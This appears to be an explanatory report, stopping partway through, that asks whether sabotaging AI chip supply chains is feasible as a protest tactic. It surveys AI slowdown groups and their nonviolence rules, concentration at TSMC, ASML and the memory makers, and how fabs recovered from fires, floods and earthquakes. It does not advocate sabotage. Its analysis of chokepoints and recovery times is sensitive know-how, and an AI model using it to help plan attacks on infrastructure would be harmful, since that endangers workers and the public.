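# Sabotage of AI hardware supply chains as a protest tactic: feasibility and strategic consequences

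## What does sabotage of AI hardware mean, and who is asking about it?

Sabotage of AI hardware means deliberately damaging or disabling AI chips, or the facilities and equipment that produce and house them, to slow or stop AI development. Neither of the two best-known groups that protest against advanced AI advocates it. The idea still keeps coming up because advanced AI depends on chips that a few companies design and make, and because many campaigners believe AI could lead to human extinction.

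Critics often raise sabotage as a taunt, saying that anyone who sincerely expected AI to cause human extinction would already be attacking the AI companies. Others raise it as a warning. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the AI safety field, said in 2025 that nobody should be surprised if people in the field started talking about using force. People in the field have occasionally talked that way. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race between them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want the work shut down.

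Neither remark concerned chips. The protest group PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work, is not inevitable, partly because it needs an unrestricted supply of extremely complex hardware. PauseAI concludes that governments could restrict that supply by law. The question about sabotage rests on the same premise, but is about restricting the supply through damage instead.

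### How an AI accelerator comes about

An AI accelerator is a chip for the calculations that AI systems need, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Engineers spend years using specialised software to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, into a set of patterns. Nvidia owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers), so it sends its patterns to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The best-known foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan.

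In the fab, machines coat a polished disc of silicon with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch some of the surface away and lay down new material. They repeat these steps, hundreds in total, until the layers form working circuits. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns. Leading-edge chips, which come from the most advanced process in volume production, typically spend months in the fab.

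A processor of this kind can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it uses high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. A packaging plant mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a common base, wires them together and tests the result. Server makers fit the finished accelerators into racks, and the data centre operator supplies the electricity, the cooling and the network that lets thousands of them work on one job.

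Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators because billions of internal numbers must be adjusted repeatedly, using an enormous quantity of text and other data. PauseAI (2024) would forbid training runs above 10²⁵ calculations unless the developer could guarantee safety. A run of that size would take a single Nvidia accelerator of the 2022 generation nearly 800 years, at the roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second it manages in practice. Ten thousand of them, sharing the work at the same efficiency, would finish in about a month. Newer accelerators are faster, but training newer models also takes more calculation.

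Running a model after training also takes chips. A large model does not fit in the memory of a single accelerator, so operators split it across several, and they run many copies to serve millions of users at once. Compute is the usual word for the capacity used to train and run models.

### Protest, civil disobedience, sabotage and violence

Lawful protest can be about hardware. In December 2025, PauseAI held a demonstration in Amsterdam to urge the Dutch government and ASML to stop the supply of machines to companies developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

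Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end, usually with acceptance of arrest. On 22 February 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. They stayed there after police told them they could carry on from the public pavement a few feet away, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial on four misdemeanour charges. She pleaded necessity, the defence that breaking the law prevented a greater harm, but the jury rejected it. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reported that she went to jail in August 2026, in what her supporters describe as the first imprisonment over a protest against AI. The judge had dismissed one count on free-speech grounds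 and sentenced her to 14 days, of which she expected to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

A padlock disables a door for a while, so the boundary between this protest and sabotage is not perfectly sharp. But the group acted in daylight, used its own chain and waited for the police. A saboteur normally hides and wants the damage itself to stop the activity, while a protester hopes publicity will stop it. In debates about tactics, sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling property to stop an activity. It differs from attacks on people, such as the attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026. It also differs from compute governance, which is the lawful control of AI by controlling chips through export rules, licences, reporting or treaty inspection. An export ban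 is not sabotage, even though it may keep more chips out of a country than any saboteur could.

People disagree about whether sabotage is itself a form of violence, and dictionaries and legal codes do not settle the question. Those who say it is not violence cite the moral difference between breaking a machine and injuring a person, and add that English has no other single word for injuring people. Those who say it is violence argue that much of the public already sees property destruction that way, and that a movement cannot repair a violent reputation by appealing to a definition. They also argue that attacks on property can escalate, since the law commonly lets owners and guards use proportionate force to defend it, and that such attacks can hurt people unintentionally. Activists linked to the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental network, set fire to buildings, which is hard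 to do without putting anyone at risk.

Only the last argument concerns the act itself, and its weight depends on the act. Graffiti endangers no one, and few people would call it violence, but an attack on Berlin's power supply early in 2026 left thousands of people without electricity. None of the three arguments makes breaking a machine morally equal to breaking someone's arm. But they give a movement reason to treat the two as closely related when it writes its rules, which is why the wording of those rules matters.

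### The AI slowdown movement and its rules

The AI slowdown movement consists of groups and individuals who campaign to slow, pause or ban the development of more powerful AI. It is young and has been small for most of its history. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by 2026 the group had organised in more than 15 countries on about $600,000 in total, and it regarded a London march of 300 people that February as the largest AI safety protest so far. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that PauseAI's UK branch drew hundreds to another London march later that year. PauseAI US, under Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

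PauseAI states on its values page that it aims to halt frontier AI development worldwide until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It wants a treaty and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would track chips and visit data centres and semiconductor plants, and PauseAI observes that the centralised supply chain makes such oversight possible. Everyone who signs its code of conduct for protesters promises to be nonviolent, obey local and national law, and cooperate with the police. After the attacks on Altman's home, PauseAI wrote in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that it rejects such acts because they are morally wrong, not merely because they would fail.

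Stop AI came out of a dispute over that rule. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI but wanted to break the law in protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. They founded Stop AI in 2024. The group wants a permanent ban on AGI and the destruction of existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4. Its proposal also calls for governments to track computer hardware "the same way we track supplies to build nuclear weapons". The group hopes to achieve this through sit-ins and blockades at offices and data centres. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares the approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

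Stop AI promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser wrote that the group refuses to work with activists who have other plans. PauseAI's rule forbids sabotage however violence is defined, because sabotage is a crime. Stop AI accepts some crimes, so its rule forbids sabotage only if damage to property counts as violence. The group reportedly thinks it does, though its proposal does not define the word.

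A written rule also works only if the people who sign it follow it. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. According to Transformer, the group said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements".

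Several other groups work differently:

- ControlAI, which dates from 2023, lobbies legislators and holds no demonstrations. It has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.
- Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election. Its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.
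- Pull the Plug, in London, favours direct action, which so far has meant interrupting industry events. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a press report, puts its membership at about 300 and describes activists unfurling a banner at a dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking.
- Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 to ask company heads to commit to a pause if their rivals did the same. One placard wished that the company's GPUs would "chip and shatter", a pun that no one at the rally is reported to have acted on.

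Researchers have drafted treaties to go with these demands. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs, and acknowledged that checking compliance would be difficult.

### Neighbouring causes

Other people oppose AI companies for different reasons. Residents who fight a new data centre usually object to the local social and environmental harm, and many would be content if the company built it elsewhere. Climate groups want lower emissions, and some break the law under rules much like Stop AI's. Extinction Rebellion's *Rebel Agreement* (2024) commits members to physical and verbal nonviolence and to protecting one another's identities around the authorities, but it doesn't commit them to obeying the law.

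Groups with these different causes sometimes work together. The climate group Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch and National Nurses United joined AI safety organisations as partners in the walkout that Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for 20 October 2026. Their partnership does not mean that they adopted each other's aims. Protesters in the San Francisco Bay Area rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that day and asked Congress for regulation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

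Anti-technology extremists are much further away. They accept violence in order to bring down modern technology as a whole. Lubrano (2026) explains in *A Silent Escalation* that they see technology as a single machine of interdependent parts and attack infrastructure in the hope that the whole will collapse. PauseAI's members, by contrast, include software engineers, and the group uses AI to translate its website. Lubrano, who studies this extremism at the University of Bath, warns against treating people who want regulation as part of it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding critic of the slowdown groups, finds this distinction too reassuring. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Her point about what the groups' message may cause is compatible with Lubrano's point about what they want.

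### Three separate questions

Whether sabotage could reduce the supply of AI chips depends on how concentrated production is and how quickly manufacturers recover from losses. Published records of fires, earthquakes and other accidents offer evidence on both.

A smaller supply of accelerators might not delay AI much, if at all. Those already in data centres would keep working, and companies short of new ones could move existing ones from less urgent jobs to training their strongest models.

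Even if sabotage caused a real delay, the movement could lose public support, or governments could start to treat AI as a matter for the police and the military, which scholars call securitisation. PauseAI and Stop AI both want governments to track chips and restrict their use, so they need the cooperation of the states and manufacturers that sabotage would harm.

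## How concentrated is the production of advanced AI chips?

A few companies dominate every stage of making an AI accelerator. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored graphic, compares the computing power that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports foundry revenue estimates from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* covers high-bandwidth memory. The last row of the table covers extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells.

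| Stage | Period | Share by company (headquarters) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Q4 2025 | Nvidia (US) 65.5%, Google (US) 21.6%, AMD (US) 5.0%, Amazon (US) 4.9%, Huawei (China) 2.9% |
| Foundry work, all processes | Q2 2026 | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4%, UMC (Taiwan) 3.9%, GlobalFoundries (US) 3.2% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Q2 2026 | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (US) 18% |
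| EUV machines | 2026 | ASML (Netherlands) 100% |

Voronoi gives a percentage only for Nvidia, and the other shares in the first row are calculated from its counts for each company. Companies may also make their chips outside the country where they are headquartered. Micron, for instance, is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

### Design

The first row is based on H100-equivalents, which convert the peak arithmetic speed of any accelerator into a number of H100s, the Nvidia model that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. One million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million. Actual performance can differ from these specifications, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI that uses the same unit. Chip companies seldom publish exact sales, and most of Epoch's estimates could be too high or too low by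 a factor of about 1.5.

Estimates of Nvidia's lead also depend on what the estimator counts. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts Nvidia at over 60% of the AI computing capacity that the major designers have supplied since 2022, while Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives it about 70% of the market. By any of these estimates, American companies design nearly all the world's accelerators, and they account for 97% of Voronoi's total.

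Google is Nvidia's closest competitor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia may not have lost much of its share, though, because the market is growing fast. Epoch estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If Voronoi's total for late 2025 grew at that rate, it would have reached about 9 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share would be 22%, almost the same as before.

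### Fabrication

The foundry figures probably understate TSMC's position in AI. They cover every kind of chip foundries make, including cheap ones for televisions. They also leave out most of Intel's output, because its fabs mainly make Intel's own chips. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete at the leading edge.

Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from processes of the 7-nanometre generation or newer. If the proportion was the same in the second quarter, TSMC's advanced processes brought in roughly 57% of all foundry revenue that quarter. Even if all of Samsung's foundry revenue came from equally advanced processes, TSMC would have about 90% of the two companies' combined revenue from them.

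Revenue exaggerates TSMC's lead in physical output, however, because the newest wafers cost the most. Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, report that TSMC shipped slightly less in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, but its revenue rose 2%. They put its share of foundry revenue at 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, so the mid-2026 figure of 72.5% continues a rise. For the last quarter of 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* estimated 72% and TrendForce estimated 70.4%, but a difference of a point or two between such estimates means little.

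According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), TSMC's competitors Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest, 2-nanometre generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, also records that Intel's process, 18A, had entered production. But these first products were a laptop processor and a phone processor that the two companies had designed for themselves, not accelerators for outside customers. TSMC then caught up quickly. Its 2-nanometre process brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third. The third-quarter share was worth roughly $3 billion, close to what Samsung's whole foundry business had earned the quarter before.

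### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise a market's concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large companies more weight. If two companies split a market 90/10, the index is 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. If three companies split it 50/30/20, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly has the maximum index of 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, which is 1.2 for the 90/10 market and 2.6 for the 50/30/20 market.

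High-bandwidth memory makes a good real example because only three companies appear in the figures. With Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter of 2026, the index is

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913,

or about 3,900, since the rounded shares add up to 101%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64%, Micron 21% and Samsung 15%, which gives about 4,760. Competition between the companies therefore increased, mainly because Samsung more than doubled its share. SamMobile (2026) notes that Samsung was the only major supplier to gain share that quarter.

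Grouping the shares by country produces the opposite trend. The combined share of South Korea's two companies rose from 79% to 83% while Micron's fell to 18%, so the concentration index calculated by country rose from about 6,700 to 7,200. A buyer worried about prices would look at the company figures, while a government worried about a crisis on the Korean peninsula would look at the country figures.

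### Why so few companies remain

Cost is the most obvious reason production is so concentrated. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, at $4 billion a year. If the fab processes 500,000 wafers a year, the construction cost comes to $8,000 per wafer. At half the volume, it comes to $16,000. A company without enough orders to fill such a fab cannot match the prices of one that has them.

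TSMC, the largest foundry, can invest far more than its competitors. It spent $40.64 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News. That is more than three times what Samsung's foundry business earned in all of 2025, and more than four times the sales of SMIC, China's largest foundry. GlobalFoundries, which once competed to make the most advanced chips, gave up its 7-nanometre programme in 2018 and has since concentrated on older kinds of chip.

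Manufacturers also learn to make fewer faulty chips as they produce more. Engineers find and correct defects with each wafer, which raises the yield, the proportion of chips that work. Suppose a wafer costs $18,000 to process and has room for 60 large processors. Each working chip costs $600 if half of them work, but $375 if 80% do. The foundry with the most customers tends to improve fastest, and its better yields attract more customers. Counterpoint describes Samsung as still working on the yield of its 2-nanometre process. The early stage is expensive even for TSMC, which attributed most of a 1.3-percentage-point fall in its third-quarter gross margin to the start of 2-nanometre production.

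Customers also find it hard to switch foundries. Each foundry issues its own design rules and tested circuit blocks for each process, and engineers lay out a chip to fit them. Moving a finished design to another foundry means redoing much of that work, which often takes a year or more, and then testing the chip again. Nvidia benefits from a similar barrier to switching, because programmers have written AI software for its CUDA platform since 2007.

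Because of this dependence, more competition in design has not brought more competition in fabrication. Tom's Hardware expects servers with custom chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own work, to reach 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. It also reports that TSMC makes the chips of all five "hyperscalers", the operators of very large data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Broadcom does the physical design of Google's TPU and orders the chips from TSMC. If Google took ten percentage points of market share from Nvidia, TSMC would have much the same business as before.

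ASML has a monopoly on EUV lithography machines, and Nikon and Canon compete with it only in other kinds of lithography. ASML and its partners spent decades turning EUV light into a production tool, and chipmakers began using it for volume production only around 2019. A second supplier would have to recover an enormous development cost from the few companies that can afford the machines, and those companies already know ASML's equipment.

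### New fabs in the United States, Japan and Europe

Governments have paid chipmakers to build plants outside Taiwan, partly because they fear a war or blockade there. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, plus a tax credit worth 25% of a company's investment, which Congress later raised to 35%. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants, Intel nearly $7.9 billion and Samsung about $4.7 billion. In August 2025 the US government turned its remaining support for Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

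The American programme has had the largest effect on AI chips. TSMC began volume production in the United States in late 2024 with a 4-nanometre process, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first US-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Intel also makes its 18A chips there. But TSMC introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. Its chief executive has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in the United States once it completes its $165 billion expansion, which would still leave most of that capacity in Taiwan.

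Japan has promised TSMC up to 1.2 trillion yen, about $8 billion, for two fabs. The first opened in 2024 and makes older types of chips, mostly for cars and cameras. Japan has also put more than 1.7 trillion yen into Rapidus, a new company that produced working 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. Until then, Japan will have no leading-edge foundry of its own.

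Europe has changed least. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors warned in 2025 that the share would probably reach only 11.7%. Germany is giving €5 billion to a joint venture between TSMC and three European companies, which plans to start making older kinds of chip in 2027. Intel makes fairly advanced processors in Ireland, but in 2025 it cancelled a much larger project in Germany.

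These subsidies have moved some production to other countries without giving buyers many more companies to choose from. TSMC's share rose by about eight percentage points between 2024 and mid-2026, a period in which its American fab began operating. The entire US grant budget is also slightly less than TSMC's capital expenditure alone for the first nine months of 2026.

### What China can make itself

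China has companies at most of the stages in the table, but they trail the leaders. Huawei designs accelerators and shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's total. Voronoi's count leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, so it somewhat understates China's share. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in one quarter in mid-2026 and almost reached Samsung's foundry revenue. However, Counterpoint attributed SMIC's growth in late 2025 to larger capacity and Chinese demand for consumer electronics, not to AI.

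SMIC can make 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV machines, which Dutch export rules keep out of China. It uses older lithography and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and gives more chances for error. Chinese engineers are working on an EUV machine, but no Chinese company sells one. Counterpoint Research found that the Chinese company CXMT had 10% of the market for ordinary memory chips in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier. CXMT does not appear in the figures for high-bandwidth memory.

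China may still supply most of its own demand for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect domestic chips to reach that share, with Huawei and Cambricon gaining the most. But that market is fairly small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. China could therefore become nearly self-sufficient and still have far less compute than the United States.

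### A high share is not the same as fragility

The Herfindahl index measures how companies divide a market, and it contains no information about their factories. If the larger company in the 90/10 market runs ten equal plants, losing one of them would cut the market's output by 9%. If each company in the 50/30/20 market has a single plant, losing any one would cut output by between 20% and 50%, although that market's index is less than half as high.

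Nvidia's share is an even poorer guide to physical risk, because Nvidia owns no fabs. ASML's monopoly affects how fast chipmakers can expand, but their existing machines keep printing wafers even if no new machines arrive.

Stocks and spare capacity also matter. A company with several months of finished chips in stock can keep delivering while a plant is shut, and one with idle production lines can make up part of the loss. Leading-edge spare capacity was scarce in 2026. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes continued supply constraints in advanced processes for AI, and The Tribune reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full. However, not all of the capacity in use was making AI accelerators. Phones still accounted for 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, and a foundry that is short of capacity can give priority to the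 customers who pay most, who are now often AI companies.

Buyers can also sometimes change suppliers. Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter, which could not have happened if accelerator designers could use only SK Hynix's product. Part of the increase may reflect prices and a new generation of memory, so it does not prove that Samsung could replace a competitor's lost output as quickly.

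Owning many plants protects a company only if the plants are unlikely to stop at the same time. An earthquake can halt all the plants in a region, whoever owns them, and a serious fault in one manufacturing process can spoil wafers at every plant that uses it.

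## How long do chip factories take to recover from accidents and disasters?

Chip factories usually return to normal within days or weeks of an earthquake, storm or small fire, but recovery from the most serious accidents has taken months. It is less clear whether a shortage can do lasting damage. The best-known argument that it can is about the hard drive shortage that followed floods in Thailand in 2011.

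### Losing wafers, weeks or machines

A fab that stops can lose the wafers in process, the following weeks' output, or some of its production capacity.

Because a leading-edge chip takes months to make, a large fab always has many unfinished wafers inside it. Manufacturers call these work in progress. Little's law, a formula from the study of queues, gives their number:

wafers in progress = wafers started per week × weeks each wafer spends in the fab

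A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a week and takes 12 weeks to finish each one has 120,000 in production at any time. If an earthquake spoils 5% of them, the company has to scrap 6,000 wafers, about four days' production, even if every machine is running again the next morning. It loses the materials and work it has already paid for, and some customers get their chips late.

Weeks of output disappear when sound machines stand idle. If the same fab stops for two weeks, it makes 20,000 fewer wafers, unless it can later run faster than usual to make up the difference. How long that takes depends on its spare capacity. If the fab normally uses a share *u* of its capacity, then

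time to catch up = length of the stoppage × *u* / (1 − *u*)

A fab running at 80% of capacity takes eight weeks to make up the output lost in a two-week stoppage. At 95% it takes 38 weeks, and a fab already running at full capacity never catches up without new machines.

When an accident wrecks a chip factory's machines or buildings, output stays lower until the company repairs or replaces them. Building a fab from scratch takes years. Construction of TSMC's first fab in Japan began in 2022, and commercial production began at the end of 2024 (Mint, *Japan's quake shakes Kumamoto, the city anchoring TSMC's ₹1.91 lakh crore expansion*). Repairs can be much quicker because the site, the staff and many of the machines are often still there.

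Chip companies lose wafers or weeks of production far more often than they lose production capacity. They stop production whenever staff have to leave or machines need checking, even if nothing has broken. Weak earthquakes are also more common than strong ones, by roughly a factor of ten for each step in magnitude. When an accident does wreck equipment, it often affects only part of a company. In October 2026, a fire broke out at Episil-Precision, a Taiwanese company that grows crystal layers on wafers. Huang (2026) reports in *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity* that the fire affected one of five production sites and that production lines were due to restart within two weeks.

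A 2013 fire at SK Hynix's Chinese operation was more serious. The company reopened an undamaged fab within days but was still assessing the damaged one, according to Handy's *SK hynix Revises Outlook on Fire Damage*. Analysts at the time thought restoring full production might take four to six months.

### Seven cases

Most of the chipmaker figures in this table come from the companies themselves, which have a motive to reassure customers but face legal penalties for misleading investors.

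| Event | What the companies lost | Cost or price effect | When output returned | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion at Sumitomo Chemical, Japan, July 1993 | Capacity to make over half the world's supply of one chip-packaging resin | Spot prices of memory chips rose by 30% to 100% | After just over four months | Large computer makers used stocks, small ones paid more |
| Thai floods, October 2011 | Hard-drive capacity, in a region with about a quarter of the world total | Retail prices roughly doubled | First plant in December 2011, worldwide volume in September 2012 | Paid more, for about two years |
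| Texas freeze, February 2021: Samsung | About 71,000 wafers | 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million) | 90% of normal by 31 March | Shortage of car parts and mid-range phones worsened |
| Texas freeze, February 2021: NXP | About a month of output at two fabs | About $100 million in revenue | First operations by 11 March | Carmakers were already cutting production |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024: TSMC | Wafers in progress | NT$3 billion ($92 million) | All machines within three days | Waited while TSMC made up the output |
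| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025: TSMC | Wafers in progress | NT$5.3 billion ($161 million) | Much of the lost output by the end of March | TSMC kept its full-year forecast |
| Kumamoto earthquake, Japan, July 2026: TSMC | Up to a week of normal output | About $14 million for a full week's halt (analyst's estimate) | Fully normal by 4 August | Little, since demand for these chips was weak |

The magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024 was Taiwan's largest in 25 years. In TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), executives said that more than 70% of the company's machines were working again within ten hours. They reported no damage to buildings or to critical machines, including those for EUV lithography, but the company had to scrap some wafers. The estimated loss reported in Reuters' *TSMC estimates losses of $92.4 million due to Taiwan earthquake*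 (2024) was less than half a percent of TSMC's revenue that quarter.

Two weeks after the earthquake, TSMC forecast revenue of $19.6 billion to $20.4 billion for the quarter. In July, it reported revenue of $20.82 billion (TSMC, 2024). Strong demand could have produced that result even if some of the lost wafers were never replaced, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large loss of output.

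The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost TSMC more. Magnitude measures the energy released at an earthquake's source, so it is a poor guide to how much a particular building shakes or the value of the wafers inside. Aftershocks also continued through the Lunar New Year holiday. TSMC (2025) again found no structural damage, but warned that quarterly revenue would be near the lower end of its $25 billion to $25.8 billion forecast. Reuters' *TSMC sees Q1 revenue near lower end of guidance* (2025) put the loss at $161 million.

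TSMC reported revenue of $25.53 billion for the quarter, slightly above the middle of the original range. In the *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the finance chief attributed this to recovering much of the lost production. TSMC's annual report records the losses from both earthquakes net of insurance claims, so the full damage was larger than the amounts in the table.

The Texas freeze kept plants shut for much longer. NXP, which makes chips for cars, stopped work at two fabs on 15 February 2021, and its staff could not safely return until 27 February. They then had to repair damage, recalibrate equipment and check the unfinished wafers. NXP (2021) expected no effect on revenue that quarter, but expected to lose $100 million in revenue the next quarter, when it would have sold the missing chips. Buyers can therefore run short of chips after a factory has restarted.

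Samsung's losses were mainly wafers. *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (Kim, 2021) reported Samsung's own loss estimate, which works out at roughly $3,800 to $5,100 per affected wafer. The trade publication DCD reported that the Austin fab took over a month to return to full capacity. An analyst quoted by Daily Maverick expected the lost output to affect Samsung's car parts and mid-range phones.

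Those effects are hard to separate from those of a worldwide chip shortage that was already under way. Carmakers had slowed production before the storm because they lacked parts (King, 2021, *Texas power failures shut down chip factories*). They had no spare chips, so they were more vulnerable than buyers would be in an ordinary year.

The largest earthquake to hit chip factories in 2026, of magnitude 7.1, struck Kumamoto in southern Japan on 28 July and killed at least 13 people. Inspection stoppages caused most of the disruption to the region's electronics companies, according to *Kumamoto quake hits electronics cluster, but impact remains concentrated in inspection-related stoppages* (Yu, 2026). Mint reported that TSMC's fab resumed work within hours, whereas Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported full recovery only a week later. Both reports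 can be right because engineers restart a fab gradually, testing its machines as they go.

*Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (Chang and Lin) cites an analyst's estimate that a full week without production at TSMC's fab in Japan would cost the company only 0.03% of its revenue for the quarter, partly because the fab makes older types of chip. The fab was also producing only about 20,000 wafers a month, against a planned capacity of 55,000, so TSMC may have been able to make up the lost production.

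### The argument that the Thai floods did lasting damage

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that Thailand's 2011 floods set hard drives back about two years and that the industry never caught up. Western Digital, one of the two largest manufacturers, restarted a flooded plant in December 2011, but other plants stayed shut until March 2012. The World Bank estimated that the floods cost Thailand about $46 billion in total, although hard drives were only one of the industries affected.

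Branwen's estimate relies on Kryder's law, which he takes to mean that the price of a given amount of storage halves every 12 months. In March 2011 he bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51. A year later the same amount of storage should have cost about $25, but it cost about $100. To convert that gap into time, count the halvings between the actual price and the expected one:

setback = log₂(100 / 25) × 12 months = 2 × 12 months = 24 months

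The price had doubled instead of halving as expected. Drives did not get cheaper unusually fast once the factories reopened, although Branwen had asked whether they would, since engineers had presumably kept developing better ones during the shortage. The cheapest 3-terabyte drive fell from $200 in March 2012 to $150 that August, then only to $130 in the following year. By August 2014, a dollar bought 33 gigabytes of storage, not the 79 he had predicted.

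Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in large numbers, said it paid 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011 and did not see that price again until September 2013 (quoted in Branwen). Industry commentators had expected the market to recover in three months to a year.

This is good evidence that prices rose above their earlier downward trend and stayed above it, but weaker evidence that the floods caused the whole delay. Worldwide shipments had recovered by September 2012, less than a year after the floods, yet the decline in prices kept slowing for years. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, but by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. A shortage that ended in 2012 does not easily explain why prices were falling so slowly in 2016.

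Backblaze's figures also cast doubt on the 12-month halving. A fall of 45% in two years means its costs were halving about every 28 months before the floods. Backblaze's average purchase price may have fallen at a different rate from the cheapest shop price. But if Branwen started from too steep a trend, his later predictions would have failed even without a flood.

Mergers may also explain the high prices. Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's drive business in March 2011, and Seagate agreed to buy Samsung's the following month, so neither deal was a response to the floods. The mergers left three manufacturers, with less reason to undercut one another. Backblaze wondered whether absorbing these acquisitions had also slowed recovery, and whether the move from desktop computers to tablets had permanently changed the market. Branwen accepts that mergers may be part of the explanation. The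 floods probably caused most of the initial jump in prices, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of the later gap they caused.

### The argument that buyers and suppliers adapt

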